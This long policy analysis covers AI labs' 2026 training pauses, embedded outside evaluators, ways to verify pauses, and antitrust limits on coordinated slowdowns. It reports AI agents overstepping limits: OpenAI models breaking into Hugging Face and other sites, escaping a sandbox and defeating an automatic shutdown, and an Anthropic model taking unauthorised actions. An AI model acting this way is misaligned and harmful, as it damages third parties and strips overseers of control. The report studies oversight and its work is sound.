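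If OpenAI was short of computing power, it would have given up little by pausing. To test this, outsiders would need to know how many chips OpenAI had moved to other work, and whether it had planned to move them anyway. The shortage Siddiqui reported came from heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI had not released by 18 August, so it can't explain the August pause, though it might have made the September one easier. OpenAI also said it was moving Astra work onto more secure systems, which suggests that in August it lacked secure computing capacity rather than chips.

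Publicity is a harder explanation to test because nearly any announcement brings some. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. A reputation for caution might attract investors, but delays and runaway agents might frighten them. The August announcement also revealed that OpenAI had an exceptionally capable model on the way. But a company looking for attention would normally announce a pause when it began. In September OpenAI also admitted that its automatic shutdown had failed, which made it look incompetent and which few outsiders could have discovered.

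Fear of regulators explains part of the August pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In July, outside experts were asking whether OpenAI had crossed this threshold, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that European law now makes policies of this kind mandatory. California can fine a company for violating its own framework. Some of OpenAI's restraint with Astra was therefore close to what it had already promised and might have been legally required to do. But the two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release, and only Astra had a suspected Critical rating, so OpenAI seems to have gone further than the framework required.

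By September the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, and legislators were urging AI companies to slow down. But President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to fear an immediate federal order. No minutes of the company's legal advice are public to show how much it worried about Congress and the states.

These explanations can all be partly true. Caution and fear of regulators have the most evidence, but they are hard to separate because regulators were worried about the same incidents. There is little evidence of a failed run or a chip shortage, mainly because only the company has the records that could confirm either.

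### What outsiders could check

| OpenAI's account | Who else could confirm it | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Its models broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face | Confirmed |
| It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Staff, or evaluators with access to training records | Its word only |
| It put its largest run on hold | The same people | Its word only |
| It restarted on 1 October | The same people | Its word only |
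| It strengthened its internal security | Outside testers | METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities |

The incidents behind the pauses are much easier to confirm than the pauses themselves. KSL reported that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each organisation can compare OpenAI's account with its own records, and such comparisons have not always favoured the company. TechSpot reported that an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government Medicare site in June, but the authorities did not learn of it until September. The evaluator Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that attempt when it announced the September pause.

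Release dates are a poor check on short pauses. AI companies often move launches by weeks in either direction, so rivals couldn't distinguish a halt of six to eleven days from normal variation. They could learn more from release dates about the hold on the largest run, because a delay of several months should eventually leave a gap between releases. But they would have to wait most of a year to see the gap, and it could have other causes.

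Chip use would be a more direct check, but chips can keep running during a pause in training. Satellites and electricity records can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, and ChatGPT ran throughout both pauses.

Current and former employees know more than these sources show, but they have signed confidentiality agreements, and those who own shares could lose money if they damage the company. Outside evaluators are the main alternative. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, announced that they had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The announcement shows that OpenAI let critics look for weaknesses and say publicly that they had found some. It also suggests that the internal tests OpenAI relied on when it decided to restart had missed some vulnerabilities.

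### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company, with access to its unreleased models and internal records. Until recently, most outside testers saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some serious risks come from models that a company uses only internally, and others depend on its procedures as much as on the model. A pause also happens inside the company, so the same argument applies to confirming one.

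Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman followed with the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
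| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see transcripts from earlier training and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its work is safe. They can ask for more, and will publicly report anything OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the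 staff.

Transluce itself writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but worried that the company was backing away from the pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had said in September.

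For a competitor, the limits on publication matter more than the limits on access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones a training pause mostly concerns. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but Transluce can disclose that the removal affected its conclusions, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee receives the full version. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits essential to the agreement. A competitor could also learn from a reported refusal, because a company that refused to confirm the dates of a pause would look suspicious.

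METR is in the best position to verify a pause. OpenAI has agreed to show METR saved versions of the model, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records from one large run. If those records are dated, METR could use them to see when training stopped and restarted. But METR was assigned to look for misbehaviour, and none of the four evaluators has announced plans to certify that a run has stopped.

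Goodfire's independence is less certain. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. A competitor should give less weight to a favourable report from a company whose main audience is OpenAI's own staff, even if the research is excellent.

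The embedded evaluators' main reports are still to come, but an earlier exercise gives some idea of what to expect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information on how it monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company then decided which private information could appear in the public version. Such a public report can establish that a problem exists, but competitors can't assume there are no problems in areas it doesn't cover.

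OpenAI also asked evaluators to give it time to fix problems before publishing them. This was one of seven principles for outside assessors that it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The request is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it would be less reasonable for a pause, because a report that arrives after training has restarted can't help a competitor decide whether to stop.

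### Research on verifying limits on training

Researchers have mostly studied verification between states, which would have more power than rival companies to demand inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether a country is following rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Using several at once would make cheating harder, since a country would have to defeat all of them. But much of the technology still needs to be built or thoroughly tested.

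*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would cap the total number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. A cap of this kind suits a permanent limit better than a short pause, because a company could stay under it for the year whether it paused for two weeks or not at all.

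Reinforcement learning, the work OpenAI paused in August, is especially hard to check from outside. Much of the computation consists of the model attempting tasks, which is similar to answering customers. Suppose a lab uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for reinforcement learning. If it pauses the training and uses all the chips to serve customers, a device that measures only how busy the chips are will show no change. An inspector would have to find out whether the lab was using the model's answers to adjust its weights, and the lab would be reluctant to show a competitor anything that detailed.

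An independent evaluator could look at the records and publish only a short answer, such as that a run stopped between two dates. This would protect the lab's secrets while giving competitors the information they most need. OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting outside checks in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to help with monitoring and coordination so that safety can keep pace with AI's capabilities, and promises more concrete proposals. Until chip-based methods are ready, though, anyone checking a pause has to rely on people, so how OpenAI's safety staff are treated matters more widely.

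### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October, eight days after training restarted, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

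The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The accounts may not conflict on the main facts. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator useful information, and a company can enforce that rule without wanting to hide a danger. Neither account suggests that the September pause was fake.

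The dismissals still make OpenAI's announcements harder to rely on, because a competitor can infer less from the staff's silence. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a pause is false, and that an employee would reveal a false pause half the time. If nobody contradicts the company, the competitor should lower its estimate to about 11 percent. If employees have become more afraid and would reveal a false pause only a fifth of the time, the same silence lowers the estimate only to about 17 percent. This holds even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing all three, as long as their former colleagues became more cautious.

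OpenAI's later conduct is somewhat reassuring. METR and Redwood published their findings about its vulnerabilities less than two weeks after the dismissals, and in November OpenAI gave METR a larger role, so it evidently had no general objection to METR. But if employees speak to evaluators only through approved channels, the evaluators lose one way to learn what the company has not thought to show them. Mowshowitz also says that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms for embedded evaluators unacceptable.

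### What a well-informed rival should have concluded

The August pause should have changed a rival's estimate of the danger only slightly, because the rival already knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic and Meta had had their own incidents. OpenAI's suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold was more informative than the pause, since other developers could infer from it what their next models might be able to do.

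Rivals got better evidence in September, when a model got past one of OpenAI's controls and the automatic shutdown failed, even though OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its controls. Rivals could learn from this without trusting OpenAI's motives, because companies seldom invent embarrassing failures. They could also test their own shutdown systems the same day. According to 北京商报, OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, so it was stronger evidence of weak controls than of a new kind of danger.

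The August pause should probably have improved a rival's opinion of OpenAI only a little, because July's intrusion was so public that even a company mostly protecting its reputation would probably have stopped something. Suppose the rival began with a 50 percent belief that OpenAI would stop when it saw a problem outsiders had not noticed, even when that meant a real sacrifice, and a 50 percent belief that it mostly protected its reputation. If the first kind of company had a 90 percent chance of pausing after the intrusion and the second kind had a 60 percent chance, the pause should have raised the rival's belief that OpenAI was the first kind to 60 percent.

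Outsiders had not noticed the escape of 20 September, so a company concerned only with its reputation had less reason to pause over it. It still had some reason, because OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing other embarrassing incidents. If a company willing to stop whatever the effect on its reputation had a 60 percent chance of pausing, and one that mostly protects its reputation had a 30 percent chance, a rival's belief that OpenAI was the first kind should have risen to 75 percent. That belief should have fallen to about 67 percent by late November if the delayed news of the restart, the dismissals and the limits on evaluators were together one and a half times as likely from a company protecting its reputation. These figures are guesses, but a rival would need quite different ones to justify full trust or none.

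Rivals should have been more sceptical about how much time they had gained. The August pause was probably over by the time they heard of it, and the September one lasted at most 11 days. The hold on the largest run might have set OpenAI back more, but it had no announced length. By mid-November OpenAI was offering METR access to its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may have been the run it had put on hold in August. If so, a competitor that had planned on a long delay had already lost its chance to catch up.

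## Anthropic's call to slow down and what other labs did

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, but neither stopped altogether. Anthropic paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also gave security work to researchers in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

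The two labs had slowed down separately. In September their leaders began to argue that the whole industry should slow down together.

### The call of 12 September

Anthropic and OpenAI had started the summer with different views on who should decide the pace of AI development. In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" it. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

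By 11 September Altman was more open to action by the companies themselves. Siddiqui reported that he raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival labs at a meeting of OpenAI's whole staff, after some employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. In an interview the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

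OpenAI may also have had a financial reason to put off the listing. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, had reported in August that some shareholders were disappointed with the company's growth. OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. Its revenue that quarter was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion.

The next morning, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and that this could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their models. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

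Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would allow enough alignment research to greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced systems go wrong. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

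| Step | Who has to act | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Each company | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised this and begun working with evaluators |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with help from their governments | Six companies had signed a voluntary accord on oversight, which set no limit on pace |
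| Coordination with authoritarian states, above all China | Governments | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work.

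These endorsements required very little of the people who made them. The messages that Berkowitz quotes from Musk and Hassabis contain no promise of action. Altman did match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators that day. He also said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). That is hard for competitors to check, because they can't observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

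David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made the same point that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Regulatory capture means an industry shaping the rules in its own favour. Sacks was in effect asking for a costly signal, and Anthropic announced one 11 weeks later.

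### Meta's refusal and the White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown on 15 September. He argued that every lab already had a strong reason to make its models safe, because customers would not want agents that failed to do what they asked. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Meta had held back Muse, its new AI agent, for several months to make it safer, and that he stressed it had done so without first asking its competitors to do the same. Later that month, he still thought companies could pause on their own over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

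Market pressure works best when the customer is harmed. Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI models that broke into its systems, and a customer might not care what an agent does to outsiders as long as it finishes the job. Zuckerberg also mentioned that companies face significant legal liability, which covers some harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay for a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth.

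Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He said companies should pause if their own products are unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that the labs train on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

Meta had a commercial reason to refuse too. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) described Zuckerberg as trying to keep Meta from being held back while it catches up with its competitors. The models of racing predict that a trailing lab will behave this way. This doesn't show that Zuckerberg was insincere, since a trailing lab that thought the danger was small would take the same position.

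On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what they called super intelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) listed its main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, and the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no binding rules for the time being.

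Zuckerberg could sign the accord two weeks after rejecting a slowdown because it dealt with oversight and let each company set its own pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later welcomed it for recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators. Better oversight could eventually help competitors check whether the others have paused, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to start a pause.

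### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, which would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Like OpenAI before its restarts, Anthropic gave no numerical test for being satisfied.

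Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's closest American rival was three months behind, a six-week standstill would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. It would use up about 23 percent of a six-month lead over a Chinese lab, or about 12 percent of a 12-month lead.

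Anthropic kept selling its current Claude models during the delay, though, as Rojas reported. The delay applied to pretraining, so Anthropic could still improve models it had already pretrained and use its chips to serve customers. If any of its other work in that time brought the next model closer, it would lose less than the full six weeks.

A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

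Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. He proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a significantly more powerful model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

A lab can keep using its old model during such a wait, so the delay to its research depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets the lab back by about 2.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back by 10 to 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the setbacks are 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters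 most.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It had moved dozens of others in the preceding months. Competitors may find these moves easier to verify than the delay, because AI researchers often know people at other labs and can learn what they are working on. If the moves last, they could slow Anthropic for longer than six weeks. They could also improve its products, since customers want models that follow their instructions.

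### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted labs to agree on the limits and to loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

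OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Raising that chance to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. Labs could compare scores only if they used the same text and the same method.

Perplexity also doesn't measure part of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or at working for hours without help, even if the model gets no better at predicting text. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning in August. A limit on perplexity would restrain pretraining, which Anthropic was delaying, more than the reinforcement learning that had worried OpenAI.

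Altman and Brockman argued that careful labs needed shared rules to avoid being left behind, and wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until those questions have answers, a rival can agree with the proposal without changing its plans.

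### What each company said and did

| Company | What it said | What it changed | What it released or kept running | Reason given for any delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry must slow its pace | Delayed pretraining, promised a 14-day wait and moved staff to safety work | Current models stayed on sale, with Claude Mythos 5.2 out by early November | A higher standard of security and alignment |
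| OpenAI | Agreed in September and proposed shared limits in November | Paused some training in August and September | Astra in early September, and ChatGPT throughout | Intrusions by its models and weaknesses in its controls |
| Google | The essay pointed in the right direction | Gave its new models to selected users first | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon | Time to improve safeguards |
| Meta | Each lab should set its own safe pace | Had delayed Muse before the essay | Muse, in September | Safety and security |
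| xAI | "Dario is right" | Signed the accord | No known interruption | No delay announced |
| Leading Chinese labs | No similar call | No known change | No known interruption | No delay announced |

The companies' statements in September poorly predicted what they did next. Hassabis and Zuckerberg took opposite sides on a coordinated slowdown, but both their companies delayed products to work on safeguards and then released them. Google offered Argon to its first outside users 18 days after Hassabis endorsed the essay. Musk's endorsement was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, but xAI announced no slowdown.

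Only Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had held back training. Both had joined the call after incidents with their own models, so comparing them with other labs can't separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the call. Meta comes closest to a useful contrast because it also disclosed an incident but rejected the call and announced no training pause. This might be because it disagreed with the call, because its incident was less alarming, or because a trailing lab is less willing to stop.

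### Influence or shared alarm

Most of what OpenAI did can be explained without Amodei's essay. Its August pause, Altman's staff meeting and the decision not to list its shares all came before it. So did a post in which its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to work with other frontier labs with or without government support. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called the July sandbox escape OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. The September pause followed another escape by one of OpenAI's models.

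Anthropic's summer pause probably wasn't a response to OpenAI's either. If it began soon after the late July incidents, it was under way before OpenAI disclosed its own pause on 18 August. Each company also had reason to pause regardless of what the other did.

The labs also faced the same political pressure in September. The midterm elections were 51 days away when Berkowitz described the day's endorsements, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with the threat from AI. That week, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Executives might have hoped that endorsing a slower pace would help them avoid harsher rules, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

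OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators is the best evidence that Anthropic influenced a rival. The July incidents gave every lab a reason to act on safety, but no particular reason to choose this measure, and Altman adopted it within hours of Amodei's essay. But OpenAI's later agreements gave evaluators less access than employees have, so Amodei's example seems to have affected OpenAI's promises more than its actions.

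Amodei also tried to spread the alarm. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A few days later, he told a conference that after a rival's accident, a company should examine its own record instead of attacking the rival. If executives followed this advice, both the incident and the essay would have contributed to their response, because executives who had dismissed the intrusion as OpenAI's problem might have taken it more seriously after reading the essay.

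Neither of the 30 November announcements probably caused the other. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure the week before, and Anthropic had scheduled its delayed run for that month. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided on the delay, so outsiders can't tell which of OpenAI's statements Anthropic had seen by then. Both companies also made their announcements shortly before a new Congress took office, when calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

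OpenAI's pauses may have meant that Anthropic would fall less far behind by waiting. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. OpenAI's two pauses of known length total at most 25 days, about 60 percent of that time, though the hold on its largest run could account for the rest. If Anthropic's executives reasoned this way, OpenAI's restraint made Anthropic's more likely without changing anyone's view of the danger.

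No other leading lab had announced a matching delay by 5 December. That is weak evidence about Anthropic's influence, because five days is little time for a company to change a training schedule and decide whether to tell the public.

### Why the rise in Anthropic's shares matters

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss, which makes it harder for rivals to believe that Anthropic gave up much.

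In the earlier example of a six-week delay, a lab that cared only about its lead gained 8 from being thought cautious and lost 9 from delaying, so it did not delay. Suppose the lab also gains 6 if its share price rises after a delay and loses 6 if the price falls. If both are equally likely, they cancel out and the lab still loses 1 by delaying. If it sees a competitor's shares jump and now puts the chance of a rise at 80 percent, it expects to gain 3.6 from the share price and 2.6 overall by delaying. Rivals could then no longer take a six-week delay as proof of caution.

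Anthropic could not have been sure of the reward. If its executives expected the shares to fall, the decision is still evidence that they were willing to give something up, even though the shares did not fall. A second lab that delays will know what happened to Anthropic's shares, so its delay will reveal less about its motives.

The same reward from investors makes restraint easier to copy. Executives who feared that their investors would punish a pause now have an example to show their boards, and even a delay meant to please the market postpones the training of a lab's next model. This could slow the industry without making any lab trust another. But investors see the announcement and not the training schedule, so a company whose training run was late anyway could call the delay a safety measure and be rewarded for it.

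One day's trading is an unreliable guide to what investors thought of the delay. The weekend before, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them and some experts thought they were overblown, but some investors may have bought shares because of them. Others may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful, or thought that it made an accident or a harsh law less likely. The prices of newly listed shares also tend to swing widely.

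Anthropic had raised $81 billion from its share sale less than two weeks earlier, so competitors had little reason to think it was delaying because it had run out of money. It could still have been short of chips or behind schedule.

### How critics and Chinese commentators read a pause

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the delay within hours. One, writing as Archimedes, asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and be about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement an employee would probably expose a false pause. RogerDearnaley thought that the staff moves and the security work made the commitment more convincing than the delay alone would have.

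Anthropic's training plan from before the decision would settle much of this argument, and embedded evaluators could check it.

Many safety advocates already distrusted the company. On the day it listed its shares, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reported that some prominent researchers had broken with the company because they thought it was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement.

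A six-week delay does not address these critics' main complaint, because they object to where Anthropic is going and the company plans to resume in January. The 14-day wait is closer to what they asked for, since it limits the use of AI to build its successor, but it is far from a ban. Anthropic's step could therefore be sincere and still fail to win them over.

Chinese reaction to OpenAI's August pause suggests how Anthropic's later delay might look in China. Yicai reported that some people online thought nobody outside OpenAI could verify its security checks, and that others called the pause fashionable marketing. One asked whether other labs would begin to cite safety when a training run went badly. Yicai also questioned whether a company would delay its models over risks that nobody had fully measured while rivals accelerated and investors demanded growth. American critics raised almost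 the same doubts.

Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepted that this limits how far American labs can slow down. If they slow by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI technology while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

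A Chinese official could easily see this as a plan to preserve the American lead. Russia and China objected similarly to the anti-satellite pledge, which came from a country that had already done its own test. The plan also gives Chinese labs a mixed incentive, because they can catch up while American labs slow down, but doing so will leave the Americans less room to stay slow. A Chinese lab that wanted the slowdown to last would have reason to hold back, but Amodei's essay offers it nothing specific in return.

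### Why labs can slow down alone but not by agreement

Competition law was an obstacle to Amodei's second step. He wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union's rules expressly cover agreements that limit technical development. A company that decides on its own to slow down has made no agreement, so these rules generally do not stop it.

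Competition authorities worry about agreements to slow down because companies can use them to avoid the cost of improving their products. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. If AI labs agreed to train more slowly, customers might wait longer for better models and pay more for the old ones.

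A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. A judge might see AI differently, since the danger extends far beyond the customers, but a lab's lawyers could not rely on that.

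| What labs might do | Likely position under American competition law |
|---|---|
| One lab delays its own training | Generally lawful |
| A second lab sees the delay and slows down without any agreement | Generally lawful |
| One lab publicly offers to slow down if a named rival does | Risky, because it could be an invitation to collude |
| Labs agree on common safety tests | Often lawful, depending on the effect on competition |
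| Labs agree to train less or release models later | Very risky |
| Labs jointly ask Congress to impose a limit | Generally protected |

The third row poses a difficulty for the conditional promises that can change a rival's choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts that had used an investor call to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. When an AI company says exactly what it will do if a particular rival slows down, its promise becomes more useful to that rival but also looks more like Valassis's invitation.

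The law therefore encourages labs to act separately while lobbying together, which is roughly what they did in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused separately, and their leaders publicly supported common rules. This gives each lab less assurance than an agreement would, because a company that slows down alone can't make its competitors slow down too.

Governments can remove the obstacle. Congress could require every large developer to observe the same limit, or exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. The president already has some power under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

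In 2026 the US government mostly offered testing. In May it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). In August it briefed companies on a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen in advance, Semafor reported. The September accord added promises about audits and oversight. A voluntary accord can't change competition law, so labs still faced a legal risk if they agreed with each other on a slower pace.

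### Who should set the pace

David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, objects that AI companies should not be setting their own pace. His objection applies even to a company that chooses well. Anthropic decided that six weeks was enough, and it will decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved sufficiently. The people who would bear most of the harm from a mistake have no say in either decision, and a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses.

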